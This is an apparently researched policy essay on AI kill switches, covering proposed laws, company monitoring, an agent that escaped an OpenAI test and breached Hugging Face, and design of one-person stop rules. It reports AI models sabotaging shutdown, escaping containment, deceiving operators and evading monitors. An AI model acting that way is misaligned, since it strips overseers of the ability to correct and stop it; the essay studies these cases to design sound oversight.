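The US government has already caused one shutdown without any of these bills. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports that the order amounted to a global shutdown because Anthropic can't check its users' nationality at scale. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) says the interruption was temporary.

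The department used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may obtain. Small Wars Journal summarises an argument by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein that the government has enormous power to treat advanced AI as a national-security asset, but no coherent legal framework for when or by what standard to use it. Lieu and Moran's bill would at least provide a list of triggers, a report to Congress and a route to court. But it might not remove the power to use export controls, and an official who found the new procedure inconvenient might still turn to them.

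The June order was aimed at foreign users, but it also cut off Americans because Anthropic had no narrower way to comply. Anyone designing a way to stop an AI system can avoid some of this by building narrower options in advance.

### California's recommendations

Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with a kill switch provision in 2024 and revived the idea in September 2026. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) lists among its reasons cases in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, worked to defeat their makers' security measures. The order itself did not require a shutoff but asked experts to consider one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

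The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November and are not law. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would require AI companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. "Immediate" implies that the order would come before any review. The governor's summary doesn't name the official who would give the order, require a second official to agree, or describe an appeal.

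A proposed California ballot initiative would instead give the decision to a group, an AI safety commission of seven appointed members, according to the Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026). The state's Legislative Analyst's Office says the commission could issue emergency orders to address imminent catastrophic harm. The Secretary in the federal bill, by contrast, must first determine that an incident has occurred. A commission is harder for one politician to misuse, but gathering enough of its members during an emergency would take time. It could avoid that delay by letting its chair issue an order that lasts until the members meet.

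Any of these officials would need to know about the emergency before ordering a stop. SB 53, California's existing law on advanced AI, took effect in 2026. It gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if the incident presents an imminent threat, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. Even the shorter limit could delay the state's order by a day, so the first stop will usually have to come from inside the company.

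Congress could also restrict what California may require. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a separate federal bill, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in incident reporting, outside audits and risk disclosure. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would instead keep state laws that protect people more than the federal rule does. Broadband Breakfast reports that no bill text has followed.

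### Britain says no

In September 2026, the UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch. According to the headline of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, the reason was that superintelligent systems created in the United States would overtake a country that stopped its own.

This objection is a fair one to halting AI development in one country, but much weaker when applied to a switch for a particular system. If an AI program in a British hospital starts giving patients the wrong doses, the existence of more powerful models in California is no reason to leave it running. Much of the public argument about kill switches mixes up halting development with stopping a particular system, and only the latter concerns whether one operator may act alone.

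### What AI companies have published

The companies' safety frameworks mainly govern planned decisions, such as whether to release a new model. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in mid-2025 left the final decision on release to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company also promised to prepare procedures for pausing training and for restricting access to a model in an emergency. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal safety group advised the company's leaders, who made the decision, and the board could reverse it. Neither document stated whether one employee could halt training or stop a public or internal model without anyone else's agreement.

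Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes how OpenAI has since overhauled its emergency response. An AI monitor reads the reasoning OpenAI's agents write as they work and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Under this rule, OpenAI's responders need a reason to let the agent continue, so they should pause it if they can't tell what it is doing. Under multi-party approval, the agent would keep running in a doubtful case, because somebody must first be persuaded to stop it. OpenAI's description leaves unclear whether one responder may order the pause, or whether anything stops if nobody answers the alert. OpenAI says it is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which wouldn't depend on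 someone being awake.

Some attacks can also do serious damage in half an hour. The attackers who wiped Stryker's devices could have erased about 13,000 of them in that time. A company could suspend the agent's most dangerous permissions as soon as the alert fires, then use the 30 minutes to decide whether to suspend the rest.

A rule that lets one person stop an AI system helps only if someone knows there is a reason to stop it. Anthropic has concentrated on whether its monitors notice misbehaviour. Its system can flag suspicious behaviour, delay risky actions and alert people. In a test for its report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, the company ran 40 simulated attacks ten times each. The monitoring caught eight of them every time, 12 only sometimes and 20 never. The attacks were designed to be hard to spot, so these rates don't apply to ordinary misbehaviour.

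The product closest to what the refund company needs is the "Agent Kill Switch" from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce. An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, everything on a company's account. The software then blocks the credentials the agent needs. If Ana's company used it, the company could let her halt the refund agent and give a larger group control of the switch for the whole account. Axios refers to "an operator" in the singular, but a customer might still be able to require a second person.

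### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agent had escaped from the environment of an internal OpenAI test that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July.

The published times cover only part of what happened. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agent reached Hugging Face. The new 30-minute rule would then have required responders to pause the agent with more than 23 hours to spare. Even if OpenAI had required three people to approve the pause, it could almost certainly have found them in that time.

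In this case, the delay that mattered came before anyone had to make a decision. An earlier alert could have saved a day, compared with the minutes that letting one employee act alone would have saved. OpenAI's estimate deserves some caution because the company built the new monitoring after it knew what the agent had done, and the next agent may behave differently. It is also unclear from OpenAI's figures how long its staff took to stop the agent once they knew about it.

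The breach was in the news when Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, but the bill might not have covered it. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. It excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. This agent escaped from a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agent reached someone else's computers, but the second exclusion would be harder to contest. Companies often run their newest models internally before they sell them, so that exclusion leaves a serious gap in a law meant for the most powerful systems.

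### Deciding to stop and being able to

An order also has to reach someone who can carry it out. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the organisation with technical control over a particular switch its "intervention owner". This does not have to be the company that developed the AI. Whoever gives the order has to work out where the incident is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to contact them, and how to check that it worked.

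Suppose the refund system uses a model that another company runs. Only that company can shut the model down, but Ana can stop the refunds by withdrawing the refund program's permission to make payments. Her own employer controls that permission, so it can arrange in advance for her to withdraw it. A narrow switch like this is safer to give to one person than a broad one because it causes less disruption, and it is quicker to use because it often needs fewer organisations to cooperate.

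The refund program isn't trying to avoid her, however. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University, consider an AI system that has escaped its operator's control. They describe six increasingly drastic responses, each of which could fail:

| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | The developer or the company using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
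| Disconnect it and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has credentials that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other companies' computers |
| Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, is unreachable or is compromised |
| Force others to cut its network connections | Internet carriers, exchanges and data-centre hosts | One missed connection defeats the effort, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
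| Cut the electricity | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut power to data centres fast enough today. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Even a successful order might do little at first, because on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent cases when they lost grid power.

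They also find that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. This is slightly unfair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep a working shutdown capability and the government to verify compliance. But a case could easily fall outside the bill, as one of the paper's examples shows. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented data centre. The agent breaks into hundreds of organisations and gives the firm false logs. The firm probably earns less than the bill's $500 million threshold, and the model's developer has no control over the adapted agent. The Secretary could order the developer to stop its own service, but that would not stop the agent.

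One reason the milder responses may fail is that people can't agree quickly enough that the AI is out of control. Colgan and colleagues add that a capable AI might prevent agreement by deceiving or coercing the people who would order the stop. A large quorum makes this easier. If any one of five operators can stop the system, the AI has to mislead all five to keep running, but if three must agree, it only has to mislead three. Requiring several people to agree still protects better against wrongful stops, as in the earlier example of five approvers.

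Another approach would let the system run only while it keeps receiving permission. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley suggests building a keep-alive signal into each data-centre chip. The chip would stop if a message from the authorities failed to arrive each minute. Nobody would have to find the right person at the right company to stop the system. But a broken cable could also stop it, and so could anyone able to block the message. Designers would need to provide a safe fallback before connecting such a switch to a data centre that serves hospitals.

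### Who might misuse a kill switch, and who might refuse to use it?

An official with the power to order a shutdown could use it to punish a company that had criticised the government, or to help a competitor. The June order against Anthropic, whatever the motives behind it, showed that one department could take a company's newest products off the market worldwide. Lieu and Moran's bill would make such abuse riskier for the official, who would have to report to Congress and might have to defend the order in court. But the company would lose business before anyone ruled on the order. Requiring the Secretary of Commerce to agree would add a check beforehand, but not a very independent one, since both secretaries serve the same president.

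The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a compulsory switch would cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. This could happen if a hostile government stole the means to shut down an AI system on which power stations or hospitals depend. The bill partly addresses this danger by requiring the department, when it writes the rules, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing a system down or moving the work to a backup or an earlier version. A switch that moved hospitals to an earlier version would be far less useful to an attacker than one that cut off their AI system entirely.

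The campaign group ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* points out that a developer who notices a serious fault in another company's AI might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to shut it down. A direct line between the companies' emergency teams would make this much faster. Companies should use it to send warnings but not to order shutdowns, because a developer could profit from halting a rival's product and might be too quick to see danger in it.

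The opposite failure, not stopping a system that should be stopped, may be more common. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch if you had one", because shutting a system down has competitive and operational costs. Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network and a supporter of the American bill, says in Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill* that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers their competitors can't. That may be a good reason to build a switch, but it gives a manager much less reason to use one on a profitable system when the evidence of danger is still uncertain.

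Letting an operator act alone helps with this reluctance, since the operator doesn't have to persuade the manager whose revenue is at stake. But the operator may still fear losing their job. According to the California Assembly analysis, SB 53 protects employees of advanced AI companies who report certain risks. An employee who halts the system first and reports afterwards would also need protection for halting it.

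## Can one person be allowed to stop an AI system without reopening the risk of misuse?

A company can let one person stop an AI system if faster stops prevent more harm than the extra wrongful stops cause. The company can influence both amounts through the design of the stop control, which limits what a thief or a mistaken operator can do with it.

### When acting alone is worth it

A one-person rule saves the minutes that a second approval would take. In return, the company accepts some wrongful stops that a second person would have prevented. Acting alone is worthwhile when

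*emergencies per year × harm per minute × minutes saved > extra wrongful stops per year × cost of each*

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to approve payments, with these invented figures. The system has two emergencies a year, and each does $50,000 of harm a minute until someone stops the system. The on-call operator can do that in three minutes, but two people need 40, so acting alone saves 37 minutes. Letting one person stop the system also causes one extra wrongful stop every two years, costing $2 million in late payments and lost business.

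| Harm during an emergency | Harm avoided per year | Cost of extra wrongful stops per year | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 a minute | $3.7 million | $1 million | One person |
| $5,000 a minute | $370,000 | $1 million | Two people |
| $5,000 a minute at first, doubling every ten minutes | $2.1 million | $1 million | One person |

With steady harm, the two rules cost the same at about $13,500 a minute.

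In the last row, the harm starts small, but by minute 40 the system is causing $80,000 of harm a minute. More than half of the avoidable harm comes in the final ten minutes. If the operators noticed the fault ten minutes later, letting one person act alone would save twice as much, about $4.3 million a year. A one-person rule is therefore most useful for faults that spread, even if they look minor at first.

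The cost of a wrongful stop matters just as much. In the earlier example, a wrongful 56-minute stop cost the refund company only $5,600. With two emergencies a year at $5,000 a minute, letting one person act alone would save $370,000 and cost $2,800. The bank could get closer to that result by making its stops narrower and easier to reverse.

*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) uses a similar model for blockchain services. It adds a cost that applies even in years without emergencies, because customers may trust a service less if a few people can freeze it. A company would add this cost and the expense of guarding the credential to the right-hand side. Elem and Talmon warn that nobody can estimate such costs with much confidence, so the model is better for finding which assumptions matter than for producing an exact answer.

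### How realistic are these figures?

The 37 minutes are plausible. Elem and Talmon examined 52 well-documented interventions at blockchain services. The median time to contain the problem was about 30 minutes when a fixed set of keyholders acted and 60 to 90 minutes when a committee did. Votes took days or weeks. The keyholder cases include small quorums as well as single keys, so the 30-minute figure doesn't measure one person acting alone. The keyholders also scored lower on the paper's measure of successful containment, at 38 per cent against 54 per cent for committees. Because the two groups faced different incidents, these scores don't show whether acting faster helped or hurt.

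A drill gives a more direct measure of how long a quorum takes. Lido, a service that invests customers' cryptocurrency in running the Ethereum network, told a committee about a supposed flaw in its software. The members took slightly under 25 minutes to find each other, decide what to do and sign a pause, according to Lido's *Renew GateSeal for the Withdrawal Queue and Validator Exit Bus Oracle*. Every signer was within reach and Lido had proposed the drill in advance, so a real emergency at night could take longer.

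Acting alone saves time only after somebody has noticed the problem. A 2022 survey of attacks on decentralised finance, *SoK*, found 87 attacked services that had an emergency pause. Only 51 of them used it within 48 hours, and one within the first hour. Most of those services would probably have gained more from better monitoring than from requiring fewer approvers.

The average harm per minute is hard to estimate because a few incidents can cause most of the harm. In Elem and Talmon's data, fewer than 50 of 601 technical attacks caused about 80 per cent of the losses. A company that enters only figures for a typical emergency into the formula will leave out most of its expected long-run harm. It should also enter figures for the worst emergency it considers plausible, with a guess at how often that would happen.

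The number of wrongful stops is the least certain figure. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that the British train operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of the passenger alarm in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Lido's emergency committees went three years without pausing anything, according to Lido's *CircuitBreaker* proposal. Any passenger can pull an alarm and walk away, while Lido's committees are small groups whose members sign with their own keys. A company's operators are more like the committees, so a few wrongful stops a year seems a better guess than hundreds. However, the committee members also had to agree among themselves before pausing anything, and an operator acting alone would not need anyone's agreement.

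### How likely is a stolen credential?

Suppose ten people at the bank each hold a credential that can stop the system, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of having it stolen. The chance that at least one credential is stolen in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. The chance that at least two are stolen is 0.43 per cent.

| Holders | At least one stolen credential in a year | At least two |
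|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.43% |

With ten credential holders, a two-person rule makes a thief about 22 times less likely to stop the system. Having only three holders also lowers the risk, but leaves fewer people who can act. The bank could give the credential only to people on its on-call rota and withdraw it when they leave the rota.

As in the earlier example of five approvers, it is optimistic to assume that holders would be compromised independently, because one fraudulent email or software flaw could expose several at once. According to Elem and Talmon, attackers took about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a lending service, in October 2024 after compromising the devices of more than one of the people who had to sign its transactions.

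Suppose there is also a 0.5 per cent chance per year of an attack that steals all ten credentials at once. The chance of losing at least one rises slightly, from 9.6 to 10.0 per cent, but the chance of losing at least two rises to 0.92 per cent, more than double what it was. Shared weaknesses therefore undermine the two-person rule most, because its advantage depends on thieves having to steal two credentials separately.

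In the original example, thieves steal an average of 0.1 credentials a year from the ten holders as a group. If every theft led to a wrongful stop, theft would cause 0.1 of the bank's 0.5 extra wrongful stops and cost the bank $200,000 a year. Stronger protection against theft wouldn't prevent the other 0.4, which would come from mistakes and dishonest insiders.

### Designing the stop

The refund company, which has five operators including Ana and Ben, could adopt the rules below. The last column shows whether each rule rests on evidence about how people or systems behaved, or only on analogy with a rule used elsewhere.

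| Step | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | It can halt refunds and do nothing else | Analogy with blockchain services |
| Provisional stop | One operator can order it, and it lapses after 12 hours unless two others confirm it | Analogy with blockchain services and emergency wiretaps |
| Alert | All five operators hear at once, including the one whose credential was used | Some evidence, from a hospital trial |
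| Confirmation or release | Two operators other than the one who ordered the stop can confirm it, and any two can release it | Analogy, supported by calculation |
| Restart | Two operators must approve it, and it happens in stages | Analogy with machines and aircraft |
| Review | Someone outside the team examines the stop within two working days | Mixed evidence, from hospitals |
| Drill | Every operator practises a stop each quarter | Limited evidence, from a few drills and incidents |

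Several blockchain services already use credentials that can only stop something. Optimism, a family of blockchains connected to Ethereum, lets its security council appoint a "pause deputy". The deputy can halt withdrawals but can't resume them, and the council can remove the deputy at any time, according to Optimism's *Stage 1 Roles and Requirements*. Under Optimism's *DeputyPauseModule*, each authorisation can be used only once, and staff should watch for any use of the deputy's key. A thief who got the key could temporarily stop customers from withdrawing money but couldn't take any.

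Optimism used to keep pause orders that several people had signed in advance. OP Labs' *Proposal Preview* explains that some software upgrades forced them to sign everything again, and that the single key removed that work. OP Labs, which develops Optimism's software, expected the key to change about every three months. It argued that the new key was no riskier, because whoever had the signed orders could already pause the system quickly. The refund company should check for similar shortcuts before assuming that its current rule requires two people in practice.

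A system can also have both a one-person stop and a group stop. Elem and Talmon describe how Liqwid, another lending service, gave its core team a switch to use when price data failed. The switch needed a single signature and was meant to work within 5 to 15 minutes. Liqwid kept a separate pause that needed four signatures.

#### What should happen at the deadline?

A deadline limits the harm from a wrongful stop, but it has to leave enough time for a quorum to gather. Lido's pause lasts 21 days. According to Lido's *CircuitBreaker* documentation, this allows about ten days for two consecutive votes, four days for a compulsory delay, and a week for analysis and coordination. The refund company can set its deadline the same way. If it allows eight hours for sleeping operators to wake up, two to investigate and two as a margin, the deadline is 12 hours.

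Letting a stop lapse can restart a dangerous system that nobody has checked. The refund company could avoid this by preparing a reduced mode. When the stop lapses, the software can suggest refunds again, but an employee must approve each one, and only two operators together can restore automatic payment. Customers then get some refunds even if nobody deals with the stop, and the suspected fault can't send money without an employee's approval. The reduced mode needs staff, so it would be little use at three in the morning, but a stop made then would lapse 12 hours later, when the office is open.

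#### Why a quorum can also be the danger

Multi-party approval assumes that most of the approvers are honest. At Lido, four of the six members of a committee must sign to approve deposits. Lido's *Deposit Security Module* warns that members could collude with the companies that run its computers and steal customers' money. Lido therefore lets any single member halt deposits, which it describes as protection that works as long as one participant is honest.

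A one-person stop can reduce misuse as well as create it. If two of the refund company's operators approved a change that sent refunds to their own accounts, Ana could stop the system without their consent. This would be useful only if the two couldn't release the stop themselves. The company could require someone from another department to approve the release whenever the person who ordered the stop accuses a colleague.

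#### Restart, review and practice

A restart should depend on evidence that the fault is fixed. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, US regulators let each aircraft fly again only once it had undergone a list of corrections, as Perez describes. Similarly, after Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, it trained a classifier to block the demonstrated method of bypassing its safeguards, then restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. The refund company could restart with 5 per cent of refunds and check them before allowing the rest.

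An operator's stop credential should be suspended after use until two colleagues reinstate it. At Lido, a committee that pauses part of the service loses the power to pause that part until a vote restores it, which prevents one committee from pausing it repeatedly. But the fault may return soon after a restart, so the company should make sure the operator on duty has a working credential before anyone restarts the system.

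Drills test both the equipment and the people. A Lido committee loses its power unless it sends a test signal at least once a year. Optimism tested its pause on a practice network in April 2025 and scheduled a live test for May (*Superchain withdrawal pause test*, 2025). Yearly drills seem too infrequent for an operator who may have to act while half asleep.

People may also fail to use a stop that works. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Boston-area station, and his clothing tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The two cases, both reported by Perez, can't show that the campaign made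 the difference, but they show why the company shouldn't assume Ana will act within three minutes just because she is allowed to.

### One stop, minute by minute

In this invented example, the refund system develops a fault at three in the morning and begins to lose $5,000 a minute.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:00 | The system starts paying some refunds repeatedly |
| 03:02 | A monitoring alert reaches Ana |
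| 03:03 | Ana orders a stop and cites the alert. The payment service refuses further refunds, and a local log records the order |
| 03:04 | All five operators receive a message with Ana's reason and the deadline, 15:03 |
| 03:34 | Ben wakes up and starts to check the bank's payment records |
| 03:40 | Ben agrees that the stop is justified |
| 04:10 | Carla, another operator, also agrees, and the stop no longer lapses |
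| 09:30 | Engineers find and correct the fault |
| 11:00 | Ben and Carla approve a restart for 5 per cent of refunds |
| 14:00 | They find no duplicate payments and approve a full restart |
| Two days later | A reviewer from another department compares the log with Ana's reason |

Under a two-person rule, the stop would have taken effect at 03:40 instead of 03:03, and the company would have lost another $185,000. The interruption until the afternoon would have cost about the same under either rule.

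Stopping the AI system doesn't recover the $15,000 that left in the first three minutes. Perez stresses that halting an AI agent doesn't undo the messages, orders and payments it has already sent. So someone has to list the completed and unfinished payments, and the company should decide in advance who does this. Ana is busy, so Ben could start the list while he checks the records.

If nobody had answered, the system would have entered its reduced mode at 15:03, after 12 hours without refunds. At $100 a minute, the company would have lost about $72,000. A single wrongful stop could not cost more than this before the reduced mode begins, unless the loss per minute grows as the interruption continues.

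### How the design copes with mistakes and attacks

The same design has to cope with people who stop the system for bad reasons, and with an AI system that interferes with the stop.

| Threat | What still works | What damage remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ana makes an honest mistake | She and one colleague can release the stop | About an hour without refunds, or $5,600 |
| A malicious operator orders a stop | The log identifies the operator, and two colleagues can release the stop | Up to $72,000 if nobody answers |
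| A thief uses Ana's credential | Ana gets the alert and reports that she ordered nothing | The interruption, and the work of finding out how the theft happened |
| Someone threatens Ana | Her colleagues can release the stop without her, or order one if she can't | The interruption, and the danger to Ana |
| Someone keeps ordering false stops | Each credential works only once until colleagues reinstate it | One interruption per credential, and operators who take the next alert less seriously |
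| The AI system obtains the credential | The credential can't restart anything or move money | The interruption, and doubt about what else the system has obtained |
| The AI system persuades a holder not to act | Any other holder can order the stop | The harm done until another holder notices |

The prospect of review may not deter an operator who is leaving the company or wants to hurt it, so the company should withdraw the credential as soon as someone resigns or faces discipline.

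Someone could threaten Ana to make her order a stop, and she should comply rather than risk her safety. The company should tell operators this in advance and promise not to punish them for complying. It could also agree with them on a discreet way to report a threat. Ana can't approve a restart alone, so threatening her is less useful to someone who wants a faulty system running again.

After repeated false stops, managers may want to abolish the one-person rule. They should first find out whether the stops came from one stolen credential, a confusing alert or an undiscovered fault, because only some of these causes would justify changing the rule.

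#### When the AI system interferes

A stop that depends on the AI system's cooperation may not work. Perez summarises experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task, despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Putting that instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's messages, made most models more likely to resist. These tests were staged. In another study with more realistic and harmless situations, models resisted shutdown about 16 per cent of the time.

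Ana's stop should therefore work by withdrawing the system's permission to pay refunds, rather than by asking the AI to stop. As Perez explains, a model's output has no effect until an ordinary program carries it out. Someone can cancel that program's access regardless of what the model writes.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) tested a way to do this. In its design, the AI agent has no lasting credentials for changing important systems. A separate program checks each proposed action and obtains a temporary credential to carry it out. When the researchers withdrew approval for waiting actions, the program began refusing them after 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 seconds at most. This is evidence that a stop can take effect quickly, although it comes from a prototype. The stop applies only to actions that haven't started, so the company would still need to deal with payments already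 on their way.

He and Yu assume that emergency credentials stay outside the agent's reach and that the agent shares none of them. The refund company should treat this as a requirement, so it shouldn't store Ana's stop credential on a computer the refund agent can use or let the agent manage the list of credential holders.

An AI system can obey too readily. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger posing as its owner. Separate software should therefore check who sent a stop order and whether that person may give it, and the agent should have no part in the decision.

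Persuasion is harder to prevent with software. The AI system would have to mislead every holder who might notice the problem to avoid being stopped, but only two to get itself restarted. Ben and Carla should therefore rely on the bank's payment records, which the system can't edit, rather than on the system's explanation of what went wrong. If they suspect that it has deceived anyone, the company should require more people to approve the restart, including an engineer who hasn't been working with the system.

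Even then, Ana's stop protects only the company's refunds, and copies of the AI may still be running elsewhere.

### Services that people depend on

For some services, an interruption could do more harm than the fault. Suppose a wrongful stop at the bank would cost $10 million because hospitals couldn't pay for urgent supplies. If the one-person rule caused one extra wrongful stop every two years, it would cost an average of $5 million a year and save only $3.7 million. If the bank could switch to a simpler payment program that limited the loss from each wrongful stop to $1 million, the average cost would fall to $500,000 a year, and letting one person act alone would again be worthwhile.

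The fallback has to include everything that keeps the system safe. In July 2013, a fire broke out on a locomotive parked above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. Perez recounts that firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. This left no engine running to supply the air brakes, and the hand brakes couldn't hold the train. It rolled downhill and derailed in the town, killing 47 people.

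An AI system may have a similar hidden role. A hospital might buy a program to schedule operations and later rely on it to warn staff about drug conflicts. If one nurse stopped the program because of a scheduling fault, the warnings would stop too. The hospital should use drills to look for such dependencies before it lets one person stop the program. It could also separate the two functions, so that one nurse could stop the scheduling without stopping the warnings.

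California's rules for oil refineries offer a compromise for cases where no safe fallback exists. After a fire at a Chevron refinery in 2012, the state required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown for safety reasons, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. That operator can act alone, but knows how to shut down the unit without causing a new accident. Perez describes the rule but gives no figures on whether it led to fewer accidents or more needless shutdowns, so applying it to AI is again an argument by analogy.

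Broad stops are also hard to keep ready. The lending service MakerDAO, now called Sky, once had an emergency shutdown that would have closed the whole system and returned customers' collateral, but it has since dropped this mechanism. Elem and Talmon see the case as showing that such options are hard to maintain, because someone could trigger them maliciously and unwinding everything takes enormous coordination. This is another reason to let one person use only narrow stops.

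### Stopping a system that defends something

An attacker may want to stop an AI system because it is protecting something. Attackers have already targeted safety equipment. Perez notes that in 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely.

A wrongful stop can cost more when it is deliberate. Suppose a bank has an AI system that blocks payments it suspects are fraudulent. If a thief stops the system during an attack that takes $50,000 a minute, and colleagues need 56 minutes to restore it, the bank loses $2.8 million. The average cost of past wrongful stops would be a poor guide to this loss, because the thief would time the attack to coincide with the stop.

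The bank still needs a way to act if the fraud system goes wrong, for example by blocking thousands of honest customers. It could let one operator stop the system from blocking payments while leaving its monitoring and alerts running. Employees, or an older program with simpler rules, would then decide which payments to hold. Switching off the monitoring as well would require two people, because a fault in monitoring usually does less immediate harm than a wrongful block.

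The alert should go to the security team and the other operators, and both should treat the stop as a possible sign of an attack until they have ruled that out. The deadline should also be much shorter than at the refund company. The bank could restore an earlier, tested version of the fraud system after 30 minutes unless two people decided otherwise. An honest operator could still stop a faulty system immediately, but a thief would have at most half an hour of weaker protection, and the security team would already be investigating.
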